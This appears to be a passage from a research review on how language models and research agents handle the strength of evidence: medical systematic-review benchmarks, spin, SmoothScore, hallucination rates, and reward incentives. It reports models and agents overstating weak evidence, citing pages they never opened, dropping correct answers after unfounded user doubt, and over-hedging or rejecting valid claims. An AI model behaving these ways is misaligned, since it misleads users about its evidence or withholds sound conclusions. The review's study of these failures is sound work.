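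The older models' results give some support to the idea that they already tended to state findings broadly before they read the abstracts. In the general science journals, 88 of the 100 original abstracts contained a broad claim. When simply asked for a summary, the four older models made one in 83 to 91 of their summaries of those abstracts. Nearly all of the increase in broad claims came from the medical abstracts, where the scientists had been more careful and had mostly kept to the past tense. Three of the four models rewrote many of these in the broader style that is normal in the rest of science. But a rate of 88% leaves little room for an increase, so the same pattern could also appear if the models broadened every claim they could.

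## Weak and conflicting studies

A single trial seldom settles whether a treatment works. Other trials may be small or badly run, and their results may conflict. Specialists therefore write systematic reviews, in which they look for every study of a question, judge the quality of each, and combine the results where they can. The best-known medical reviews come from Cochrane, an international non-profit organisation. Researchers can give a model the studies behind a Cochrane review and check whether it reaches the reviewers' conclusion.

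### How reviewers grade evidence

Cochrane's reviewers grade the certainty of evidence on the GRADE scale as high, moderate, low or very low. The grade reflects how far they trust an estimate, whatever its size. Randomised trials usually start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the grade if they find certain problems, chiefly risk of bias, imprecision, indirectness and inconsistency. (They also lower it if they suspect that researchers left unfavourable results unpublished.)

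Risk of bias is the chance that flaws in a study's design or conduct distorted its result. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which some schools tested contacts of Covid cases daily and let them attend, while others sent them home for ten days. Test data for staff were missing from about a quarter of the schools that sent contacts home and a sixth of those that tested them daily. If infected staff were more likely to go unrecorded in one group, the comparison would be wrong however many schools took part.

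Imprecision means that the confidence interval is too wide to support a decision. In the same trial, the rate of symptomatic infections under daily testing was an estimated 0.96 times the rate under isolation, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.22. Daily testing might therefore have reduced these infections by a quarter or increased them by about a fifth. The reviewers concluded that its effect on infections was uncertain.

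Indirectness is a mismatch between the studies and the question, such as when trials that measured cholesterol in 40-year-olds are used to answer a question about heart attacks in old people. It is the problem of scope applied to a whole body of studies.

Inconsistency means that studies differ by more than chance would explain. In one large trial of the cholera vaccine Shanchol, vaccinated people's risk of cholera over two years was 0.24 times that of people who received a placebo. In another it was 0.55 times. Reviewers measure such disagreement with a quantity called Q. For each study, they take the distance between its result and the weighted average, divide it by the study's standard error and square it. Q is the sum of these squares. If k studies differ only by chance, Q should be about k − 1. For the two cholera trials, it was 19.9 instead of about 1. The share of the variation that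 chance does not explain is

I² = (Q − (k − 1))/Q

which here is 18.9/19.9, or 95%.

Such disagreement also widens the interval around the combined estimate. Reviewers average the logarithms of the risk ratios and weight each study by 1/(s² + τ²), where s is its standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the true effect from place to place. If τ were zero, the two trials would give a combined ratio of 0.32 (interval 0.27 to 0.38). With the reviewers' estimate of τ, the ratio is 0.36 (interval 0.16 to 0.81). The vaccine works, but its average effect is much less clear, and the reviewers graded the evidence as moderate.

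### Why counting studies is not enough

Someone without these tools might count the studies for and against a treatment, which can miss good evidence that it works. Suppose five trials test whether antibiotics prevent infections after an operation. In each trial, 12 of 100 patients without antibiotics get an infection, compared with 6 of 100 with them. The difference is 6 percentage points with a standard error of 4, so each trial's interval runs from −2 to 14 points and none of the five results is significant. Combining the trials divides the standard error by √5, and the interval becomes 2.5 to 9.5 points. This is good evidence that antibiotics help, although counting the significant results would suggest that they don't.

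Adding trials makes a count of significant results more misleading. If the true difference is 6 points, a trial of this size has about a 32% chance of finding a significant benefit. The chance that most trials find one is 19% with five trials and 3% with twenty-five.

Counting the studies on each side can also make a useless treatment look good. Ten small trials might all favour a treatment because the patients knew they were getting it, while one large trial that hid this from patients found no benefit. Combining the results doesn't solve this problem, because averaging keeps any bias that the studies share. Reviewers have to check how researchers ran each study.

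Models may also favor well-known studies. Wang and Chen (2025) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* that models tended to prefer answers supported by more frequently cited studies, even after allowing for publication year. Citation counts may roughly indicate quality, but a frequently cited trial can still be small or badly run.

### The MedEvidence benchmark

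In an early study, *Appraising the Potential Uses and Harms of Large Language Models*, Yun, Trikalinos and colleagues (2023) showed model-written drafts to 16 experts on systematic reviews. The experts objected that the drafts drew strong conclusions without evidence and did not assess the risk of bias. But the models wrote those drafts without being given any studies.

MedEvidence, a benchmark by Polzak and colleagues, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks how an outcome, such as the risk of infection, compares between one treatment and another. The model reads the studies that the reviewers relied on, as full texts where these are freely available and otherwise as abstracts. It then answers "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data".

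The best of 24 models, DeepSeek V3, answered 62% of the questions correctly, with an interval from 56% to 68%. GPT-4.1 answered 60% correctly. All the models got the same 53 questions wrong. Some of the errors occurred because several models often failed to give one of the five permitted answers, but even the valid answers were right only 58% of the time on average. No model reached 60% on questions with a single source, so conflict between studies was not the only difficulty.

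The models did worst where the reviewers had called the effect uncertain, and the better models often answered "no difference" instead. All 24 models were wrong about the school trial. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" because the result was not significant, although the confidence interval also allowed for a sizeable benefit or harm.

Polzak and colleagues' benchmark uses the label "no difference" both when reviewers found no difference and when they found no significant difference. One question concerns a device that closes a small hole in the heart to prevent strokes. Three trials had found no significant benefit in their main analyses, though one came close to significance. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect" and was marked wrong. In 2017, two new trials and longer follow-up of one of the earlier trials found fewer strokes after closure, so "uncertain" had been the better answer.

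The label "lower" similarly covers both "X reduces Y" and "X may reduce Y", so a model that chose "uncertain effect" because the evidence was weak could lose marks. The 38% of DeepSeek V3's answers that were marked wrong therefore include overclaims, underclaims, and some answers that were arguably right.

Polzak and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to act as a Cochrane reviewer, summarise each study's design and participants, and grade the study using a table of evidence levels. The model then answered from its summaries. This helped the five weakest models but made several of the best ones worse, and DeepSeek V3's performance fell by nearly 20%. Models still did worse when the evidence was less certain.

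Advice about study quality may still be useful despite this failure. The table ranked studies mainly by type, with randomised trials above observational studies, so it offered little help with a randomised trial that had a lot of missing data. The summaries may also have left out figures the models needed.

### When the studies disagree with the review

Polzak and colleagues conclude that models, unlike human experts, struggle to evaluate evidence critically. Part of their evidence is that DeepSeek V3 answered 92% of questions correctly when all the sources agreed with the review, but only 41% when none did. This seems to show that the model believed studies the reviewers had good reason to doubt.

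However, DeepSeek V3 also produced the measure of agreement. It answered each question from one source at a time, and a source counted as agreeing with the review if DeepSeek V3's answer matched the review's. "No sources agree" therefore means that DeepSeek V3 got the question wrong from each source on its own, possibly because it misread them. In a question about another cholera vaccine, for instance, it overlooked that the comparison was with a placebo. If it made such a mistake when reading a single study, the benchmark would record that the study disagreed with the review. For a question with only one source, the comparison is nearly circular, because the same model answers the same question from the same study twice.

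Even if the labels were perfect, a model's wrong answer could have another explanation. In the example of the five antibiotic trials, each trial alone suggests "no difference", but together they support "lower", so no single source agrees with the correct conclusion. A model that got this wrong would have failed to combine the evidence, which is a different fault from trusting poor studies.

Other evidence for the conclusion avoids this circularity. Accuracy also rose with agreement in other models, which had no part in producing the labels, though models may just find the same questions hard. Accuracy rose with the reviewers' GRADE ratings too, but questions with the answer "uncertain effect" mostly come from the bottom of the GRADE scale, so this trend partly repeats the finding that models rarely choose that answer. A cleaner test would give a model two versions of a trial report, identical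 except that one has a lot of missing data, and check whether the model is less confident about that one.

### Spin in abstracts

A model that reads an abstract also reads the authors' interpretation of their results. That interpretation can include spin, which is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found spin in about 60% of abstracts of trials with no significant effect on the main outcome.

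One study tested 22 models on 30 abstracts of cancer trials, using both the original abstracts, which contained spin, and versions that earlier researchers had rewritten to remove it. One original concluded that a treatment was "at least as effective" as its comparator, while the rewritten version called it "not more effective". The models rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. In the earlier study, human experts had rated treatments 0.71 points higher when the abstract contained spin. Spin raised the ratings of all 22 models by more than that.

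The spin also carried over into plain-language summaries for the public. Three models rated the treatments again from these summaries, and their ratings averaged 2.5 to 4.3 points higher, depending on the model, when the summary came from an abstract with spin.

The rewriting changed some of the information as well as the tone. The neutral version of that example left out a favourable secondary result and added the death rates, which were similar for both treatments, so some drop in the ratings could be reasonable. But the human experts read the same pairs of abstracts, so the changed information can't easily explain why the models' ratings changed more than theirs.

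Many of the models could recognise spin when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% of the abstracts correctly, and the average was 67%. Yet even the models that scored above 80% were swayed more by spin than the experts were. Similarly, some models in the source-reliability experiment could identify the better source but did not rely on it. Yun and colleagues found that suitable prompts could reduce the effect of spin. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

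### Agents that look for the evidence themselves

Newer tests let a model search for studies instead of supplying them. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) gave four open-weight agents 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. The agents could find the review itself, and usually did. They missed the direction of the effect in 3% to 7% of runs, and they named a GRADE level within one step of the reviewers' at least 96% of the time. But they often described the effect in words that didn't fit the reviewers' grade.

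| Certainty of evidence | Suitable wording | Runs with unsuitable wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | "reduces" | 10% |
| Moderate | "probably reduces" | 29% |
| Low | "may reduce" | 48% |
| Very low | "the evidence is very uncertain" | 5% |

Most of the unsuitable wording (78%) was too strong. Even when an agent had read the review, it overstated the effect in 18% of its answers. Nearly half of the overly strong statements in the whole study were unhedged claims that a treatment made little or no difference. Gumus leaves it to physicians, who are reviewing the scoring criteria, to decide whether these claims should count as errors. They probably should when the evidence is of low certainty, since such evidence often can't rule out a worthwhile effect, as in the school trial.

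In a second condition, Gumus hid Cochrane's reviews and limited the agents to evidence that existed when the reviewers did their search. Two AI coders, who did not see the scores, examined a sample of answers. Of the 17 failed answers, 10 mainly understated the certainty of the evidence and 2 overstated it. Of the 11 passing answers, 7 overstated it and 1 understated it. The understatements often matched the evidence the agents could find. Gumus did not test any of the leading commercial models.

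Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, tested AI agents with the Cochrane reviews hidden. They split each answer into single statements and checked how many the review supported and how much of the review's conclusion the answer covered. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.41 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.31, where 1 is perfect. These scores do not measure overreach directly, because an answer also loses marks for omissions and for true statements that the review doesn't mention. In 18 of the 20 agent logs they examined, Jung and colleagues also found faults in how the agents combined evidence. These included treating evidence that reviewers had called "very uncertain" as firmer than it was.

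They also tested three public services, Google's AI Overview and AI Mode and the medical service OpenEvidence, without hiding the reviews. Between 51% and 59% of the answers contradicted the review at least once, but long answers have many chances to go wrong. If an answer contains thirty statements and each has an independent 2.5% chance of contradicting the review, 53% of answers will contain a contradiction. These percentages are therefore weak evidence of how serious the typical error is.

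### SmoothScore

Most questions have no Cochrane review to use as a standard. Singha Roy and colleagues instead compare an agent's report with the documents it cites. Their procedure, SmoothScore, measures "smoothing", in which a report turns mixed or limited evidence into a more decisive conclusion than the documents support.

A model first extracts the report's main conclusions, usually around six, along with any hedges and conditions. For each conclusion, one agent searches every cited document for supporting evidence, and a second searches for evidence that limits or contradicts it. The findings are then grouped by topic, such as cost or accuracy, so that evidence on the same point can be compared. Finally, GPT-5 judges how much the conclusion would have to change to match the evidence. It is instructed not to count the items on each side and to treat repetitions of a finding as one.

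A score of 1 means the conclusion can stand, 2 means it needs a caveat, 3 means its scope or confidence has to change, 4 means it has to become much narrower or openly mixed, and 5 means it has to be replaced. Singha Roy and colleagues count scores of 3 or more as material overstatement.

They tested seven systems on 125 questions from four datasets, mostly about AI and computer science. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages across the datasets.

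| System | Conclusions scoring 3–5 | Conclusions scoring 4–5 | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% | 9–19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% | 16–30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–8% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% | 1–4% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% | 29–74% |
| DR Tulu | 59–68% | 7–13% | 0–1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% | Unknown |

Gemini Deep Research wrote the longest reports and generally cited the most documents. But within any one system, reports that cited more documents were not consistently worse, so the number of sources probably doesn't explain Gemini's high rate. The wording of the question seemed to matter. When asked which of two approaches was more promising, agents tended to pick one and drop the qualifications.

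One of three recurring patterns was unsupported composition, in which an agent joins separate findings into a conclusion that nobody has tested. One report listed three ways to make large AI models cheaper to run and concluded that using all three would keep even huge models fast. Each had worked in some settings, but no source included a test of all three together.

Scope expansion means stating a result from particular conditions as a general rule. One report described a family of image-recognition models as less prone to overfitting (learning accidental features of the training data). According to the sources, these models can be more prone to overfitting when they have little training data.

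Premature closure means presenting an open problem as solved. For example, one report said that a method for training AI on several institutions' data without pooling it "fundamentally resolves" the difficulties caused by differences between their data. The sources showed that the method only reduces those difficulties.

### Citing pages without opening them

Agents often cite a page after reading only an extract in their search results. On the largest dataset, Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and 45 of its 65 reports cited no page it had opened. The median extract was 585 characters long, or roughly a hundred words.

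Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of its cited pages on the same questions, but this figure is harder to interpret. Anthropic's search tool returns encrypted page content, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of each page the model had read without opening it. QUEST opened the largest share of its cited pages but still overstated its conclusions more often than Luna. Another model read the pages for QUEST and passed on only what seemed relevant to QUEST's stated goal. This filtering may have removed evidence against the conclusion QUEST was forming.

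### Full documents and better instructions

Singha Roy and colleagues then tested two remedies on 61 of the questions. In the first, they turned off web search and gave the agent the full text of every document its original report had cited. In the second, they instructed the agent to state the conditions behind each result, report disagreements between sources, avoid combining separate findings into a stronger conclusion, avoid conclusive language without clear support, and say when the sources do not support a conclusion. The table gives the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

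| | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The two remedies together reduced the rate by more than the sum of their separate effects. For Luna, the instructions alone reduced it by 4 percentage points, the full documents alone by 6, and both together by 17. Full documents let an agent find the limitations, but it may still leave them out unless asked to report them.

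The improved conclusions could still include a useful recommendation. One question asked how hospitals could train AI on their records together despite technical and legal barriers. Luna's original report called a combination of several safeguards the most credible approach, and its conclusion scored 3. When given the documents and instructions, Luna still recommended the combination but added that the documents did not show it would eliminate either kind of barrier, and this version scored 1.

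The experiment may still make the remedies look better than they are. The instructions closely match the faults the judge looks for, so they partly coach the agent for the test. SmoothScore also has no penalty for excessive caution, so a report could score well by hedging everything. The number of main conclusions per set of reports fell by only about a tenth with both remedies, which suggests that the agents did not simply stop drawing conclusions. But nobody measured whether the remaining conclusions had become too cautious, as conclusions did in the *CalBrief* pilot.

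### How far to trust the scores

Two of the researchers checked GPT-5's judging by scoring 73 conclusions themselves. GPT-5 gave exactly the same score as the first researcher 56% of the time and came within one point 93% of the time. The two researchers agreed with each other about as often (58% and 96%). But of the conclusions that GPT-5 scored 3 or more, meaning materially overstated, the first researcher scored only 62% that high. That researcher considered the rest acceptable or in need of only a caveat.

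The percentages also depend on the judge. GPT-5 gave the Luna conclusions in this sample an average score of 1.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them 2.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them 2.9. The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, because all three judges and the first researcher put the three systems in the sample in the same order, with Luna best, DR Tulu next and Gemini Deep Research worst.

The size of the gap between systems is less certain. The first researcher gave Luna an average score of 2.0 and Gemini Deep Research 2.7, a difference of 0.7 points. GPT-5, the judge, gave them 1.7 and 3.0, a difference of 1.3. OpenAI makes both GPT-5 and Luna, so GPT-5 may favour a writing style that it shares with Luna, though 73 conclusions are too few to distinguish such a preference from chance.

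SmoothScore also treats the cited documents as the only evidence, so an agent that states a well-established fact but cites one weak source for it will get a poor score. The score is therefore a better measure of whether readers can rely on a report's citations than of whether its conclusions are wrong.

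## Holding back a conclusion and wording uncertainty

A model can most easily avoid overstating by saying less, which SmoothScore does not penalize. Whether it should say less depends on what it lacks.

Suppose the company with the new website design asks a model what year a rival firm opened its first shop, and the model doesn't reliably remember the date. The model is missing a fact, so it should say it doesn't know or look the date up. Next, the company forwards ten emails from customers who felt strongly enough to write in, and asks which design customers prefer. These emails don't support a conclusion about customers in general, and a better memory wouldn't help. Finally, the company sends the answers of the ten customers chosen at random, seven of whom prefer the new design. These answers do support a conclusion, and the model has to word it with the right degree of certainty, for example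 "a majority probably prefers the new design".

A model can do well on one of these tasks and badly on the others, so each needs its own test.

### Not knowing a fact

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests language models, measures how often they guess. Its AA-Omniscience test has 3,000 factual questions, and a model may decline to answer. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly. A model that gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, gets 150 wrong and declines the other 150 has a rate of 50%.

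In October 2026, the lowest rate among leading models was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. (Effort is how much a model reasons before it answers.) At the high end, Artificial Analysis reported 59% in November for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The rate can change quickly from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor.

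A model with a lower rate can still get a larger share of its answers wrong. Suppose one model answers 70% of questions correctly and has a rate of 59%. It answers 17.7% of all questions incorrectly, so about 20% of the answers it gives are wrong. Another model answers 30% correctly and has a rate of 25%. It answers 17.5% of all questions incorrectly, which is about 37% of the answers it gives.

The rate is also a poor measure of how a model handles thin evidence. Every question on this test has an answer that a better-informed model could give, so a model that had memorised every fact would never need to decline. But if that model had only ten emails from volunteers, it would still have to withhold a conclusion about customers in general. It would then have to judge the evidence in front of it, rather than its own memory as it does when deciding whether to decline a factual question.

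Bi and colleagues provide a little direct evidence on whether the first skill carries over to the second. They gave their accident and defect cases to Abstain-R1, a small model that other researchers had trained to decline unanswerable questions. It scored 28, while the model it was built from scored 39 and always giving the same verdict would score 50. But 44% of Abstain-R1's runs ended without a verdict, which counted as wrong. Its failures were mostly unfinished investigations, so the low score is limited evidence about its judgement.

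### Leaving a case open

One case in that study concerns a small aircraft that twice failed to climb. On the third take-off it reached about 20 feet and hit trees. A later test found one weak cylinder in the engine, but nobody had supervised the test, and the maintenance records were missing. The official finding was that the engine had partly lost power for undetermined reasons.

Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, treated the cylinder reading as proof of a serious engine defect and closed the case. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the loss of power and wrote that its cause could not be determined, but still closed the case. A version of Qwen that Bi and colleagues trained left the case open, citing the unsupervised test and the missing records.

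They trained this version on 545 worked investigations that GPT-6 Sol wrote after seeing the official analysis. Many of these investigations ended with the case still open. They then trained it further with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, with small deductions for formatting errors. The table shows percentages for the 64 test cases, 23 of which had an official cause. GPT-6 Sol judged the results in the last three columns.

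| Model | Closed cases with a known cause | Left undetermined cases open | Overstated the evidence | Made no causal claim | Right cause, not overstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 81 | 19 | 97 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100 | 59 | 91 | 0 | 9 |
| Qwen after examples | 45 | 93 | 35 | 27 | 43 |
| Qwen after examples and rewards | 81 | 85 | 38 | 31 | 36 |

Gemini named the right cause in 84% of the cases and the untrained Qwen in 54%, but Gemini overstated its conclusions almost as often as Qwen did. Being better at finding causes evidently did not make it much better at recognizing when the evidence establishes one.

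Gemini's 91% depends partly on how overstatement is defined, though. Gemini gave a definite verdict in 17 of the 41 undetermined cases, and the judge, which had seen the official verdicts, marked all 17 answers as overstated. In the aircraft case, someone who read Gemini's text and ignored its verdict would have learned roughly what the official report says. The more lenient judge, Claude Sonnet 5, put Gemini's rate at 55%. Training also had a large effect under that judge's scoring, with the trained model's rate falling from 81% to 11%.

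Overstatement fell by 62 percentage points after training on examples, partly because the model more often made no causal claim. The share of answers without one rose from 3% to 27%. That increase can explain at most 24 points of the drop, so the model also became more careful when it did make a claim. Still, about half of the answers that made a claim overstated it (35 out of every 73).

Withholding a conclusion was often correct, since the official investigators had left most of the test cases undetermined. But the model trained on examples also held back when the cause was known, reaching a conclusion in only 45% of those cases. When it left a case open, it named specific missing evidence in 32% of its answers, whereas Gemini did so every time. An answer like "the maintenance records are missing" is more useful than "the evidence is insufficient" because the investigator then knows what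 to look for.

Further training with rewards restored most of the lost conclusions, but the model's verdicts then depended less on the evidence. In the evidence-removal test from the first section, the model trained only on examples closed 26% of cases when the supporting items were removed and 52% when other items were removed instead. After training with rewards, it closed 61% and 77%. The rewarded model's reported accuracy may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose which version to report partly by its results on 22 of the 64 test cases.

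Changing the prompt alone helped little. When prompted to keep a written list of hypotheses and the support for each, the untrained Qwen still overstated in 95% of its answers. The important part of training was the cases that stayed open. A version trained without them never left an undetermined case open and overstated in 84% of its answers.

### Explaining a bad night's sleep

Fitness and health apps have begun to use language models to explain things like why a student slept badly on a particular night. Users have little to check these explanations against, because nobody publishes findings on such events the way investigators eventually do for accidents.

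In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three models on data that earlier studies had collected from college students' phones, wearables and surveys. They picked days when a student's activity, sleep or mood was well below their usual level. Each model received the figures for that day and the two before it, and had to explain what may have caused the drop. In half of the runs, the researchers also told the model to keep its claims to the evidence listed, mention missing data, separate observation from inference, and express uncertainty when support was weak.

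Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each of the 14,922 explanations for sixteen faults, such as naming a cause that the data didn't support or presenting speculation as established fact. The table shows the average number of faults per explanation. The ranges cover the three collections of data.

| Model | Plain request | Told to keep to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 3.2–3.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.2–2.7 | 2.0–2.4 |
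| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.9–1.9 | 0.7–1.1 |

The instructions reduced the number of faults by 37% to 42% overall, depending on the collection. They worked very well for GPT-5-nano and hardly at all for Qwen. The models rarely got the order of events wrong. They typically described the unusual day correctly and then added a cause, such as stress or fatigue, that the data did not show.

The instructions to be careful reduced unsupported causes and diagnoses more consistently than they reduced overconfident wording in the remaining claims.

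Giving the models more data did not reliably help either. The researchers added phone use and conversations, and then location or the academic calendar. Llama's faults fell sharply in two of the three collections, but GPT-5-nano's rose slightly in all three. Zhu and colleagues suggest that extra details can supply material for a story without showing that the story is true. A deadline in the calendar makes stress more plausible, but it doesn't show that the student was stressed or that stress caused the bad night.

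Many of these days may have had no special cause. The researchers counted a day as unusual if it was at least one standard deviation below the student's recent average. If a student's days followed a bell curve, about 16% would qualify, or more than one a week. For many of those days, "this is within your normal range" would have been a better explanation than the causes the models proposed, but the plain request encouraged the models to look for a cause.

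Adding "may" does not always fix an unsupported claim. Zhu and colleagues argue that a phrase like "may suggest stress" is still unsupported when nothing in the data points to stress. That seems right, because "suggest" presents the data as a sign of stress. A model could instead write, "Stress is a common reason for a bad night, but these figures can't show whether it was yours." This offers the student a possible cause without claiming that the sensors detected it. The checklist covers whether an explanation identifies a cause the data don't support, so a strict judge might mark both sentences as faulty.

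The size of these effects therefore depends on how the judge applied the checklist. Two of the researchers independently marked 100 explanations and agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation contained any fault, but this check did not compare their marks with Claude's. The improvement in GPT-5-nano is too large and consistent to be due only to how the checklist was applied, but the small differences for Qwen are less certain. All three models are small, so the results may not hold for leading models.

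### When a hedge tells the reader something

Under the first section's test, a hedge should change with the evidence. If seven of ten randomly chosen customers prefer a new design in one survey and 700 of 1,000 do in another, a model that writes "the results suggest that customers prefer the new design" for both fails the test, because a reader can't tell from "suggest" which survey was small. The wording should move from something like "probably" for the small survey to a plain statement for the large one.

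Calibration is the usual measure of whether a speaker is as sure as they should be. A model is well calibrated if the claims it rates 90% likely are right 90% of the time. But a model can be perfectly calibrated on average and still fail the test above. Suppose it draws 100 conclusions from small samples, of which 80 are right, and 100 from large samples, all of which are right. If it rates all 200 conclusions 90% likely, it is perfectly calibrated, since 180 are right, but its ratings don't help users tell which conclusions are less reliable.

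Another common measure, the Brier score, does notice the difference, but only slightly. It is the average of

(q − y)²

where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a lower score is better. The model that always says 90% scores 0.09. A model that says 80% for the small samples and 100% for the large ones scores 0.08. A researcher who compared only these two numbers could easily think that the models were about equally useful. Varying the evidence behind one question, and checking whether the stated certainty moves, exposes the difference at once.

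Readers disagree about how strong uncertainty words are, as the annotators in Belem and colleagues' study did, which is a problem numbers don't have. Even if a model chose carefully between "may" and "probably", its readers might miss much of the distinction. Giving the reason for the doubt, as in "only ten people answered, so the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 90%", leaves less room for misreading.

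Some evidence suggests that models do vary their hedges. In Gumus's experiment with Cochrane reviews, the agents mostly chose suitable wording when the certainty of the evidence was high or very low, but did much worse with the intermediate grades, where most of the difficult decisions lie.

A model's certainty should also stay the same when the evidence does. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* tests this by asking a model whether a piece of causal reasoning is valid or flawed. Whatever the model replies, the next message adds no information about the reasoning and only says that the answer may not be accurate and asks the model to rethink.

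Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned 75% of its correct answers after this message, and its accuracy fell from 97% to 27%. GPT-5.2 abandoned only 13% of its correct answers, and its accuracy fell from 88% to 85%. Some users know better than the model, so their doubt can be a reason to check an answer again. But because Sonnet had been right about 29 times as often as it was wrong, switching would be the better bet only if users were at least 29 times as likely to express doubt when it was wrong as when it was right, and in this experiment the doubt followed every answer.

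### Why models might learn to sound sure

Developers train most chatbots partly on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model scores answers higher for sounding sure, the chatbot will learn to sound sure whether or not it is right.

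*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models tended to give higher ratings to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of how good the answers were, and that models trained with them expressed too much confidence. When the researchers changed how the reward treated confidence, the models' stated confidence came closer to their accuracy, and the models performed about as well as before. This is better evidence of the cause than a comparison of models before and after training, because only the reward changed. But the models were small and stated their confidence as a number, so the study doesn't show how much of the unhedged prose in today's leading models has the same cause.

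People probably don't always prefer confident answers, either. In the survey by Peters and colleagues, most people who made a choice preferred a hedged wording, and very few preferred the unhedged version. However, they were choosing the best wording for a scientific result, and someone deciding what to do tonight about a sick child may rate an answer differently.

Training can reward confidence even without human raters. Bi and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for the point that grading answers simply as right or wrong encourages guessing. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs c points. An answer with a probability p of being right then earns on average

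p − (1 − p)c

which is more than zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of one point, it pays to answer when the chance of being right is above 50%. With a penalty of nine points, it pays only above 90%.

Published rankings can create the same incentive for developers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the firm's overall index and avoiding wrong guesses makes up 5%. With these weights, a model that knows half the answers and declines to answer the rest would raise its expected score by answering one more question only if that answer is more likely right than wrong. The index therefore discourages wild guesses but still rewards the model for stating as fact an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

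Penalties for guessing address whether a model answers, but not how sure it sounds when it does. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026), by Damani and colleagues, trains a model to state a probability q along with its answer and subtracts the Brier penalty from the reward. The reward is

y − (q − y)²

where y is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q equals p, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating or by false modesty. At that point the average reward is p², which means that the model still earns more by finding a better answer. Damani and colleagues report that ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse, while this one improved it without reducing accuracy.

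All these schemes assume that each question has a right answer. When the evidence leaves a question open, the right response may be conditional, such as "if the customers who didn't reply think like those who did, most customers prefer the new design". The grader of *StatABench* must mark an answer false if it contains only conditional statements and no conclusion. That rule is reasonable for a test whose questions have definite answers, but a model trained with such a grader on questions the data can't settle would learn to avoid conditional answers even when they are correct.

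Rewarding caution directly can also go wrong. In one experiment, Bi and colleagues added a judge's marks for well-supported conclusions to the reward for a correct verdict. Overstatement fell to 19%, the lowest rate in the study, largely because the model declined to conclude. It now reached a conclusion in only 17% of the cases with a known cause.

### Claiming too little

A user may never notice that an overcautious answer is a failure, because it contains nothing false. Tests that check only for overstatement also miss this failure. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* therefore scores models separately on accepting valid causal claims and rejecting invalid ones.

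Among the simplest claims, all five models rejected at least 96% of the invalid ones, but their results on the valid ones varied widely.

| Model | Valid claims accepted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 93–100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 78–97% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 78–97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 45–74% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% | 26–55% |

In one example, someone strikes a match, friction creates heat, and the sulphur ignites. The claim is that striking the match caused it to light. Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected this as an oversimplification, because the match also needed oxygen and still air. Its point about oxygen was true, but every cause works only under suitable conditions, so by this standard nothing would cause anything. The same reasoning would lead a model to reject the result of a well-run drug trial because recovery also depends on sleep and diet.

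The yes-or-no format made the problem worse because models could not answer "yes, with a qualification". The intervals are wide because there were only 50 valid claims, but the gap between Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo is much too large to be due to chance. Both Claude models are from 2024 and long out of date.

The paper also reports that a newer model can hedge more than an older one. In its hardest category, models judged claims about what would have happened otherwise, and could answer "valid", "invalid" or "conditional". GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92% of the time and rejected 20% of the invalid claims. The older GPT-4 Turbo rejected 75% of them.

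These figures are hard to reconcile with others in the same paper. Its error breakdown lists 59.5% of GPT-5.2's answers as correct and 15% as excessive hedging. If 92% of the answers were "conditional" and 59.5% were correct, at least 32.5% must have been both "conditional" and wrong, more than twice the 15% listed as excessive hedging. The figures may come from different runs. The paper also attributes the 20% to hedging in one place and to accepting invalid claims in another.

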